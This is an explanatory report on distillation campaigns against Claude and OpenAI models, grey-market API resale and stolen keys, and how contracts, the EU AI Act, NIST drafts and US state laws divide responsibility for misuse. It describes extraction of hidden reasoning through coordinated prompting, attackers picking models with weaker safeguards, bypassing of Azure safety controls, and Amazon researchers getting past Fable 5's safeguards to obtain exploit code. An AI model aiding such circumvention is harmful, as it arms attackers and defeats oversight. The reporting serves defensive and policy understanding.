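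Most of this evidence is about accounts, but some comes from the prompts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Many honest customers might ask for the same thing, but the prompt became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

### Bigger campaigns after the bans

The campaigns continued after the February disclosure. In a letter to US senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ThreatCluster's June summary, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven Chinese laboratories.

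| Laboratory | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
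| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

Moonshot and DeepSeek still had large-scale access months after Anthropic named them. The two columns don't show exactly how fast distillation grew, because the periods differ in length and Anthropic may have become better at finding it.

Alibaba's campaign had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the campaign's traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a ban on one laboratory's supplier could disrupt other laboratories, at least until they found another supplier.

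Per-account usage limits wouldn't have helped much. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which is fewer than many honest users send in an hour. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about 850 per account, which is high for a person but not for a coding agent.

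Those Moonshot customers believed they were using the company's own model, Kimi, but Moonshot showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer, who Anthropic judged was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of one person. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company revealed valid passwords. Anthropic's investigators later read material that these customers had meant for Moonshot.

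OpenAI found a campaign against its models in July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that tried to extract the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot at the core of the campaign but wasn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group. It had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning, and that nobody broke the company's encryption or got into stored conversations.

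Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reported that by November OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation. OpenAI attributed some attempts to DeepSeek, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Anthropic says Google published a tracker of distillation threats in 2026.

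### Moving to the weaker safeguard

The September report also contains some of the evidence that the argument about exempt channels lacked. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because, Anthropic says, they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

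The group switched models and developers rather than clouds, but the move shows a determined group comparing safeguards and choosing the easier target. In its section on biology, Anthropic also lists abuse of zero data retention among the ways researchers tied to hostile states routinely evade its controls. Anthropic gives no count, so outsiders cannot tell how much misuse has moved to channels that keep no records.

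### Replies and doubts

Most of the accused companies have said little. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba didn't immediately answer a request for comment. Neither did Z.ai when The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported on Anthropic's defences in October. Moonshot denied in July making its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

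Anthropic has published detailed conclusions but little raw evidence, so outsiders have to trust its attribution. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some critics saw the February accusations as an attempt to get tighter US rules for Chinese competitors. Others thought it hypocritical for a company that had trained on copyrighted work to object to training on its own output. The hypocrisy complaint doesn't make the accounts any less fraudulent.

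PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* relayed a different worry, that Anthropic had in effect announced how easily it could identify its users. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. The methods used to find a proxy network could also identify an ordinary user who wanted to stay anonymous.

It is also unclear how much the copying helps. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to the February accusations, calls the issue complex. OpenAI tested part of the question in *Combatting adversarial distillation* by training copies of one student model on a stronger model's work. One copy was trained on the exact hidden reasoning, the other only on what users normally see, including a summary of the reasoning. OKDIARIO reports that the copy with the exact reasoning usually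 did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing power in the test. This suggests that hiding the reasoning makes copying harder, but a competitor can still learn a good deal from ordinary answers.

If distillation works well enough, people can get similar skills from models whose use no developer or cloud company can monitor. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, for example, is an open-weight model that people can run privately. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, a US government centre judged it the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber work. Anthropic found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get round. It is still unknown how much of the model's cyber skill came from American models.

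### The grey market

Many customers of proxy services are developers in China, rather than laboratories, who want a model that its maker doesn't sell there. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes an investigation by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found services that charged as little as 10% of the official price. Suppliers collected free credits, misused company discounts or divided a $200 subscription among dozens of people, and some used stolen cards.

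Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security audited 17 of these low-priced services and found that many substituted a different model for the one advertised. Access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test on which Google's own API scored nearly 84%. The operators also record what passes through their servers. Several Chinese developers told Qian that selling these records was the real business and that the cheap access was a way to attract customers.

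DeepLearning.AI's article cautions that a ChinaTalk report on this market relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, but Anthropic's findings support the point about conversation records. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A ban can stop new conversations but can't recover transcripts already sold. Anthropic also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

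Independent measurements show that the market is large. According to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026), the security company Team Cymru scanned the internet for relay servers and confirmed 10,867 in eight days, and the count later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 servers were spread across 457 hosting networks, and no provider hosted more than about 11% of them, so no single hosting company could shut down the market.

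Team Cymru also found that 17 relays sent about 81 GB to Anthropic's API and received 1.4 GB back. This might be automated distillation, but the researchers couldn't read the requests and didn't claim to know. Ordinary programming could explain some of the imbalance, because coding agents resubmit long files and conversation histories and so send far more text than they receive.

Ordinary criminals also buy resold access. A Chinese app studio used it to run more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. In two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 users talked to over 4,700 invented characters. The standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. The studio used other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and shared details with the other AI companies,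 because each would otherwise have seen only its own part of the fraud.

### Stolen keys and cloud accounts

In the September report, Anthropic describes criminals it suspects of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters. They stole a company's AI keys by breaking into its software suppliers, so the company could have lost the keys even if its own systems were well guarded. The criminals then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

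Other thefts gave the group access to whole cloud environments. In one case, it used a single developer's stolen token (a temporary digital pass) to gain full administrative control of a company's cloud in about three hours. Another suspected member copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for Microsoft's cloud, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic doesn't say whether the thieves used these logins to reach AI models, but they did use stolen access to Claude to help with the break-ins.

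Microsoft dealt with an earlier and simpler form of this trade in December 2024, when it sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a US federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft, the group collected Azure OpenAI customers' credentials from public sources, bypassed the service's safety controls and resold access to people who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group used. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, who were in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Although the models were OpenAI's, Microsoft was the natural company to bring the case because it ran the service, held the account records and had the customers whose keys were stolen.

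In *Artificial authentication*, Graeber explains why keys like these attract thieves. An Azure OpenAI key works until someone replaces it, and the logs don't show which person used it. If an employee signs in through Microsoft's identity system instead, the log records an identity for every action. Graeber recommends using these logins and limiting which networks can reach the service.

Graeber suggests that companies that still need keys store them in a digital vault that logs each time a program fetches one. If a request reaches the model and no program has fetched the key within about two minutes of it, someone may be using a copy. Programs that keep the key in memory for hours would cause constant false alarms, so a company with such programs would have to change them before using this check.

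Replacing keys often also limits the damage. Anthropic requires its approved security professionals to replace theirs weekly, and the same practice could have cut the ShinyHunters suspects' access from three weeks to one. But if the company stored the new key with the same supplier, the suspects might have stolen that too.

Spending alerts are better at catching heavy use of stolen access than light use. Suppose a company normally spends $300 a day and sets an alert at $600. A reseller who runs up $5,000 overnight would trigger it, but an attacker who spends $20 a day planning a break-in would not. A hard spending cap would stop the reseller, but legitimate users would lose service once the reseller had used up the budget.

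Location alerts have a similar weakness. They work if a London firm's key is used from a country where the firm has no staff. But Team Cymru found 304 relays in a single cluster at American hosting companies, so a US customer's stolen key might still appear to be used from within the US.

### Tighter sign-up and its costs

In February, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. It now also asks for proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and bans users who don't provide it. According to Qian, grey-market sellers responded by recruiting people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person. Identity checks therefore make each account more expensive but don't stop a supplier who can spread the cost over many customers.

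*突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, reported that since about 2 November OpenAI had limited how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. On 8 November many users said they had lost their accounts, especially people who shared or resold them, though some said they had done neither. OpenAI hadn't explained the bans when the article appeared, so the link to resale is a plausible guess.

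In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic reported the best results so far. It estimated that new methods had cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some in less than two hours, and set lower usage limits for persistent offenders. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. However, if the attacker is using a stolen key, the charge goes to the victim's account.

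Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that the figures come from Anthropic's own evaluation. They measure stolen reasoning, not all copied answers. Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences. Distillers also use third-party clouds and other developers' models, so some may have switched to those.

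### What companies can tell each other

The main defence against this is sharing indicators, which are clues that another company can look for in its own records, such as a relay's internet address. Anthropic shares them with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI shares them with other developers, and it sent its findings about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Team Cymru has given the addresses of the relays it found to the AI companies affected.

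Suppose Anthropic bans 500 accounts run by a proxy network and sends their addresses to AWS. AWS can search its own logs for those addresses and may find 40 accounts that use Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic couldn't have found those accounts on its own, and without the tip AWS might have seen nothing wrong with any of them.

The method works less well when the network changes its addresses or sends traffic through home internet connections. Alibaba's accounts used home connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. If AWS blocked every address on a list, it could cut off an honest household or the next company to rent the same server, so an indicator is a better reason to examine an account than to close it.

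Separate account systems also limit what the companies can conclude from a match. Anthropic and AWS use different codes for their customers, so neither can tell from a code alone that two accounts belong to the same person. A payment card could link the accounts, but card details are usually personal data, and European privacy law requires a company to have a legal basis for sharing them. Even if AWS confirms that an address appeared in its logs, Anthropic can't compare prompts from the two channels as it compared those on its own API, because the text of Bedrock requests stays with AWS.

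Safety identifiers don't solve this because each customer creates its own. Customer-side alerts may reach only the company whose key the thief is using. If a customer has zero data retention, the provider can still match addresses and billing details but has no old prompts to check.

A warning also helps only if the company receiving it has a defence to apply. After the July campaign, OpenAI strengthened protections for hidden reasoning in its own products and worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts that had moved through their services. But it still had to bring partner-hosted versions of its models up to the same standard. Until it did, an extraction method that no longer worked on OpenAI's API might still have worked on a partner's platform.

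## Who is responsible under contract and law

A company can be responsible for misuse of a model in four senses: it may set the rules, detect breaches, act on them, or answer for the harm, usually by paying. In the developer's own app, one company does the first three. On a cloud platform, each responsibility can fall on a different company.

Suppose a software firm's coding tool uses Claude Fable through Amazon Bedrock, and an attacker uses the tool to break into a hospital's server. Anthropic wrote the usage policy that the attacker broke. AWS holds the prompts that might reveal the attack. Only the firm can close the attacker's account without affecting its other users. The hospital wants compensation, and the contracts tend to place much of that cost on the firm.

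| | Claude app | Anthropic's direct API | Claude Fable on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the rules | Anthropic | Anthropic, and the customer for its own users | Anthropic and AWS, and the customer for its own users |
| Detects breaches | Anthropic | Anthropic and the customer | AWS and the customer |
| Removes one end user | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| Suspends the customer | Does not apply | Anthropic | AWS, though Anthropic's terms also reserve this right |
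| Answers for misuse under the contract | The account holder | The customer | The customer |

### Three rulebooks for one product

According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, so a firm that uses it there agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms even though AWS runs the model. The seller varies by model. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, and links to their licences.

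The Anthropic terms posted there, dated 18 August 2025, allow the firm and its users to use Claude only in line with Anthropic's usage policy and list of supported countries. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party summary, gives 12 November 2026 as the effective date of the current usage policy and lists cloud customers among the people the policy covers.

AWS adds a Responsible AI Policy, which covers other developers' models as well as its own (AWS, 2025). The policy forbids deliberate disinformation, unlawful tracking and the use of someone's likeness without consent, and customers may not let others do these things either. The firm must follow both Anthropic's and AWS's rules. It also needs its own terms because its users may have no contract with either company for the tool.

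Google's rules depend on the model. Its own acceptable use and prohibited use policies cover Gemini, while Claude is governed by Anthropic's commercial terms, which have a separate section for the most capable models. In Microsoft Foundry, many models come with a licence from their developer. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says that this licence also determines how far the developer is accountable for the model and its outputs.

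Customers can struggle to find out which contract applies. In *Clarification Need*, a post on Microsoft's forum, Meyer (2026) asked whether Anthropic's standard agreement or its deal with Microsoft governed the retention of Claude data in Foundry. A Microsoft moderator replied that Anthropic's terms, Microsoft's data protection addendum and the commercial agreements between the two companies were all relevant, and that some provisions might not be public. Anthropic has since published more about retention in Foundry, but customers still can't read any private agreements between the two companies.

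All these contracts make customers responsible for their users, whom they may not know. OpenAI holds API customers responsible for all input, including input from their end users. OpenAI's *Service Terms* also require customers to ensure that end users use the API only as its documentation allows. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* requires organisations on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans to tell their users that Anthropic's policies apply.

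Anthropic's wording has become stricter. In its March 2024 terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) asked customers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their users comply. A firm that moderated its product and banned offenders could have met that standard even if one attacker evaded its controls. The 2025 terms on Bedrock apply the usage policy directly to customers and users, and a single user's breach gives Anthropic grounds to suspend the firm.

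Under the 2024 terms, Anthropic could check little because it received usage data, such as the volume of a customer's requests, but not the content.

### Questions, suspensions and appeals

The companies can request information from customers before cutting them off. Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. AWS can ask for materials, including copies of the customer's apps, and can require the customer to help trace a problem to its source.

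On Bedrock, AWS may have more reason to question a firm about its activity than Anthropic, which wrote the policy. AWS might see a suspicious prompt and email the firm about it. Anthropic has a contractual right to ask about the same activity, but without the prompt's text it may not know there is anything to ask about.

If the firm's answer is unsatisfactory, how much access it can lose depends on the cloud provider. AWS may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock. Google Cloud may suspend or end access to its Agent Platform or to Google Cloud services more broadly, so a firm that also runs its website and customer database there could lose access to those too. In documentation archived in March 2025, Microsoft limited the possible loss for Azure OpenAI customers to Azure OpenAI resources and capabilities.

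That documentation also described the fairest of the three companies' procedures. Microsoft would email the customer once it had confirmed abuse and, unless the abuse was severe or recurring, would typically let the customer explain or fix the problem and prevent a recurrence. AWS and Google also ask for explanations, but their abuse-monitoring pages give no deadline for a reply and describe no formal appeal. AWS refers customers with questions to their account team or its support service.

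Anthropic's terms normally require it to give a customer 30 days to correct a serious breach before it ends the contract. But it can suspend access as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer or any user is breaking the rules. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access after the customer fixes the problem, but accepts no liability for losses during the suspension.

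For a company that depends on the model, suspension is the more urgent threat. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that 60 employees at Belo lost access. According to the article, Anthropic's email cited its usage policy without specifying the alleged breach, and offered only a Google Form for responding. The article doesn't establish whether Belo had broken a rule. Either way, a company can't easily investigate a breach, or remove the user behind it, if nobody tells it what happened.

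The formal dispute process is much slower, too slow for a firm whose product has stopped working. The two sides have 45 days to settle informally, after which either can go to arbitration. Arbitration takes place in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and in San Francisco for everyone else.

### When the customer turns monitoring down

OpenAI's customers with zero data retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring take on responsibility for their users' compliance. Ordinary customers are already responsible for their input, so the practical difference is probably larger than the legal one. Because OpenAI's reviewers have no text to reread, customers with these arrangements have to detect more of the misuse themselves.

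Microsoft warned customers of the same trade-off in July 2025. It said that its detection might be less accurate without human review, and that customers should be ready to respond to a notice if they wanted to avoid an interruption. For a hospital, this means having someone on duty who can find the flagged request in the hospital's logs and is allowed to read it.

### Who pays for the harm

Anthropic's terms on Bedrock treat the two sides' potential losses differently. Suppose the firm with the coding tool paid $60,000 for Claude over the past year. If Anthropic breaches the contract and the firm loses $1 million in sales, the terms bar the firm from recovering that revenue and limit other damages to $60,000. If the hospital sues Anthropic over the attacker's use of the tool and wins $5 million, the firm may have to pay for Anthropic's defence and the full judgment. The firm's promise to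 cover these costs is called an indemnity, and the $60,000 limit doesn't apply to it.

The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of the law or breach of the agreement. Anthropic gives customers a separate, uncapped indemnity, but only for claims that their authorised use of Claude infringed someone's intellectual property. That indemnity wouldn't cover a claim against a firm because its user broke into a hospital's computer systems.

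The hospital hasn't signed any of these contracts, so they don't determine whom it can sue. It could bring a claim against the attacker, the firm, AWS or Anthropic, and a court would decide whether any of them had breached a legal duty to the hospital. The companies would then use the indemnity to settle who bears the cost. If the firm goes bankrupt, Anthropic may have to pay despite the indemnity.

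Customers can be responsible for misuse even when someone stole their access. AWS's customer agreement makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their account, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused the problem by breaching the agreement. Anthropic's terms also make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. They require the customer to tell Anthropic promptly about a suspected break-in, so a firm that discovers a stolen Bedrock key should notify both AWS and Anthropic.

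People who use the Claude app accept a similar rule. Anthropic holds them responsible for all activity under their account.

### Reporting child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case in which the law overrides a privacy promise. US federal law requires online service providers that know of apparent CSAM to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the country's clearinghouse for such reports, but doesn't require them to search for it. OpenAI therefore keeps images that its systems flag, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), so that staff can review them and make any required report.

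The company that sees CSAM normally reports it. For ChatGPT and OpenAI's direct API, that is OpenAI. On Bedrock, AWS may store and review a flagged image to determine whether it is CSAM, and may then report it to NCMEC or another authority. Anthropic never receives the image, so it can't report it. By the same reasoning, Microsoft would presumably report for OpenAI's models on Azure, Google for the version of Claude it manages, and Anthropic for Claude in Foundry.

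The customer may also have to file a report. AWS warns customers that the law might require them to take further action, and that they are responsible for doing so. For example, a company that finds an abusive image on its photo-sharing app can't assume that AWS's report fulfills any reporting duty of its own.

Reports from both AWS and the app's operator may be more useful than one report. AWS knows which company owns the account, but the operator may know the name, email address and internet connection of the person who uploaded the picture. If only AWS reports the picture, investigators may have to ask the operator for these details, which it may have deleted by then.

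The exceptions to ZDR also leave a gap for text. OpenAI's standing exception and AWS's detection process for CSAM concern images. In 2024, Congress extended the reporting duty to the online enticement of children, which can happen entirely in text. But a provider has to report only what it knows about, and if its classifiers miss such messages under ZDR, it may never learn of them.

### The EU AI Act

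The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and extra duties on those whose models pose systemic risk. These are the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

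All providers of general-purpose models must also give documentation to downstream providers, the firms that build AI systems on those models. The firm with the coding tool would need this information to understand what Claude can do and where it is weak. If the firm believes a model provider has broken the rules, it can complain through a dedicated channel described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

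The downstream firm must also make sure its chatbot tells people they are dealing with AI. If it offers a product for high-risk work, such as recruitment, it will face much stricter rules. A firm that retrains a model heavily enough can itself become a model provider. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

A cloud company that only hosts someone else's model is probably not the model's provider under the Act. AWS could therefore hold all the text from a Claude customer without having the systemic-risk duties for Claude, which would stay with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can have these duties for the models they develop themselves.

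Several dates changed in 2026, and some parts of the Act still don't apply.

| Rule | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Chatbot disclosure and deepfake labelling | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual content or CSAM | In force since 2 December 2026 |
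| High-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The postponements come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in late July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says many high-risk obligations would otherwise have started on 2 August. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* emphasizes that the delay didn't affect the duties for general-purpose models.

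The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a provider to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a model provider at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The channel can also determine which regulator is in charge. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for an AI system when the same company, or one in the same group, developed both the system and its general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would therefore oversee both the Claude app and the underlying model. If a French company built a product on Claude, a French authority would normally supervise the product, while the AI Office would still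 oversee the model.

The Digital Omnibus's new ban on sexual content shows the difference. The AI Office would be responsible for Grok's own app because xAI makes both the app and the model. The Office also covers AI built into very large online platforms, such as X. If an unrelated company used xAI's API to make a "nudifier" app, a national authority would normally be responsible. The European Commission said the ban would apply from 2 December, so there has been almost no time to see how the regulators divide such cases.

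The AI Office may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the projected staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves many details open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers that sign it commit to writing a safety framework, deciding in advance what level of risk they will accept, monitoring a model after release and assigning responsibility for these tasks within the company.

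They also commit to reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadlines range from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, counted from when the provider learns its model was involved.

That starting point matters on a cloud platform. If the attacker in the earlier example shut down the hospital's systems, AWS might find the relevant prompts, but Anthropic would have to tell the AI Office. The deadline might not start until Anthropic learned from AWS, the firm or a news report that Claude was involved. Under the chapter, providers should make it easier for downstream firms and users to report incidents to them, but a cloud company that hasn't signed for that model has made no matching promise to report incidents.

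### NIST's unfinished guidance

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called AI 800-1, is the US document that deals most directly with this division of work. It is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency whose guidance is usually voluntary. It mainly covers large models that could seriously threaten public safety or national security.

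NIST gives most of the work to the model's original developer. It asks developers to predict how people might misuse a model, to test the safeguards, and to delay or restrict a release if they can't manage the risk. It also asks them to monitor their APIs, hosting platforms and other distribution channels after release, while protecting users' privacy. NIST explicitly counts a cloud provider's API as a distribution channel.

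The draft recognises that developers can't do all of this alone and recommends that they ask the operator of each channel to monitor for misuse and share information about that monitoring. It also suggests that developers document how they monitor every channel and how they check that the methods work. Transparency reports should explain how safeguards differ between channels, as far as developers can without helping attackers.

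There are fewer recommendations for other companies. Cloud providers that supply computing power should help to protect the model's weights from theft. Platforms that host models can write terms of service that reduce misuse, monitor for it, and report what they find. Firms that build products should use the developer's information to manage the risks of their own products. AWS both supplies computing power and hosts models through Bedrock, so the recommendations for both roles would apply to it.

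If companies followed this advice, Anthropic would know how AWS searched for misuse of Claude and how well the search worked, even if Anthropic never saw a prompt. AWS currently gives customers less information than this on its public pages.

But the guidance is still a draft. NIST invited comments on the second version, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed it as under consultation in December 2025. In a March 2026 overview of its AI work, NIST (2026) included three later documents in the same series but not this draft, AI 800-1. NIST seems to have put the draft aside, though it hasn't announced a withdrawal.

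In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on handling AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants saw a problem: model providers, resellers and cloud companies control records that an investigator might need. They called for contracts with audit rights, promises to preserve evidence and requirements that suppliers report incidents.

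NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible second part about harm from misuse and malfunctions. This second part could eventually do some of what AI 800-1 was meant to do, but it would mostly help companies after an incident. AI 800-1 also covers decisions made before a release.

### State laws in the US

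Recent state laws divide responsibility by the type of harm. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers catastrophic risks and applies to companies that train the most advanced models. The largest must publish a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The law doesn't impose similar duties on cloud companies for models they only host. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

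California's SB 243 puts the duties for companion chatbots on the operator that offers the chatbot to the public. The operator must, for example, have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A company that builds a companion app on someone else's model can't leave those duties to the model's developer, and people harmed by a violation can sue the operator.

Another California law, AB 316, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that another company was at fault. In the hospital's lawsuit, the firm couldn't defend itself by arguing that Claude had acted autonomously, but it could try to show that Anthropic's safeguards or AWS's monitoring had failed.

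### Who should carry the main duty?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For misuse, who that is depends on what each company knows, what it can control and how much prevention would cost it.

NIST gives good reasons to start with the developer. The developer knows most about how it built the model and what the model can do, decides how to release it, and can act before any customer is involved. If Anthropic trains Claude to recognise a new way of asking for help with a biological weapon, the improvement can reach every channel. If this were left to customers, thousands of firms, most of them without biologists, would each have to discover the problem separately.

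The problem with holding the developer responsible is that it may never see the misuse. A law that made Anthropic pay for every attack through Bedrock would give it a strong reason to demand the text, which customers objected to in June. Anthropic might also refuse to sell through clouds that wouldn't share it, leaving hospitals and banks with fewer ways to use the model.

The cloud company often has the records Anthropic lacks, and it knows who pays for the account. It can compare the activity of many customers and stop a reseller that has signed up under several names. However, it sells models from many developers and may not know the weaknesses of each one. If it were responsible for all misuse, it would probably store and read more of its customers' text.

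The customer is usually best placed to remove an individual user. The maker of an accounting tool knows that its users have no reason to ask for malware, and it can close an account in minutes. But a small firm can't be expected to recognise an espionage campaign that specialists at Anthropic might miss. Some customers are also the attackers, and imposing a duty on a dishonest firm prevents nothing unless another company enforces it.

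These strengths suggest that the duty should be divided. The developer should be responsible for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, the customer for ignoring misuse by its own users, and whoever stores the records for searching them competently and warning the others. Today's contracts follow this division fairly well in who sets and enforces the rules, but poorly in who pays for losses. The firm owes Anthropic the same indemnity even though AWS had the attacker's prompts for three weeks and overlooked them.

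Making the record holder pay for misuse it overlooks would correct that, but a company liable only for misuse it could have found in its records could reduce its liability by keeping none. US law on CSAM has a version of this weakness, because it requires providers to report the CSAM they know about but not to search for it. A fairer payment rule would therefore also need a minimum standard of monitoring. A company could meet that standard using records its customers hold, but not by deleting all records and doing no checks.

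## Withdrawing a model from every channel

A developer sometimes has to withdraw a model from all its customers at once. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of its newest model, three days after releasing them. It withdrew them in response to a US government order to cut off foreign users.

### From Amazon's test to the order

Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, according to other outlets' accounts cited in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its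 own initiative. One source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model.

Besides testing Fable 5 as an outside party, Amazon was selling it on Bedrock. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a separate court case in April, lists AWS as one of two companies that own at least 10% of Anthropic's stock. Amazon's warning is more credible because it stood to lose money from a shutdown, although it also develops competing models.

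The two sides describe the next day differently. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had not heard before about a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if hours of argument came before a short final deadline. But Anthropic needed more than two weeks to fix the problem and get the controls lifted, so a 90-minute deadline left it little choice but to withdraw the model.

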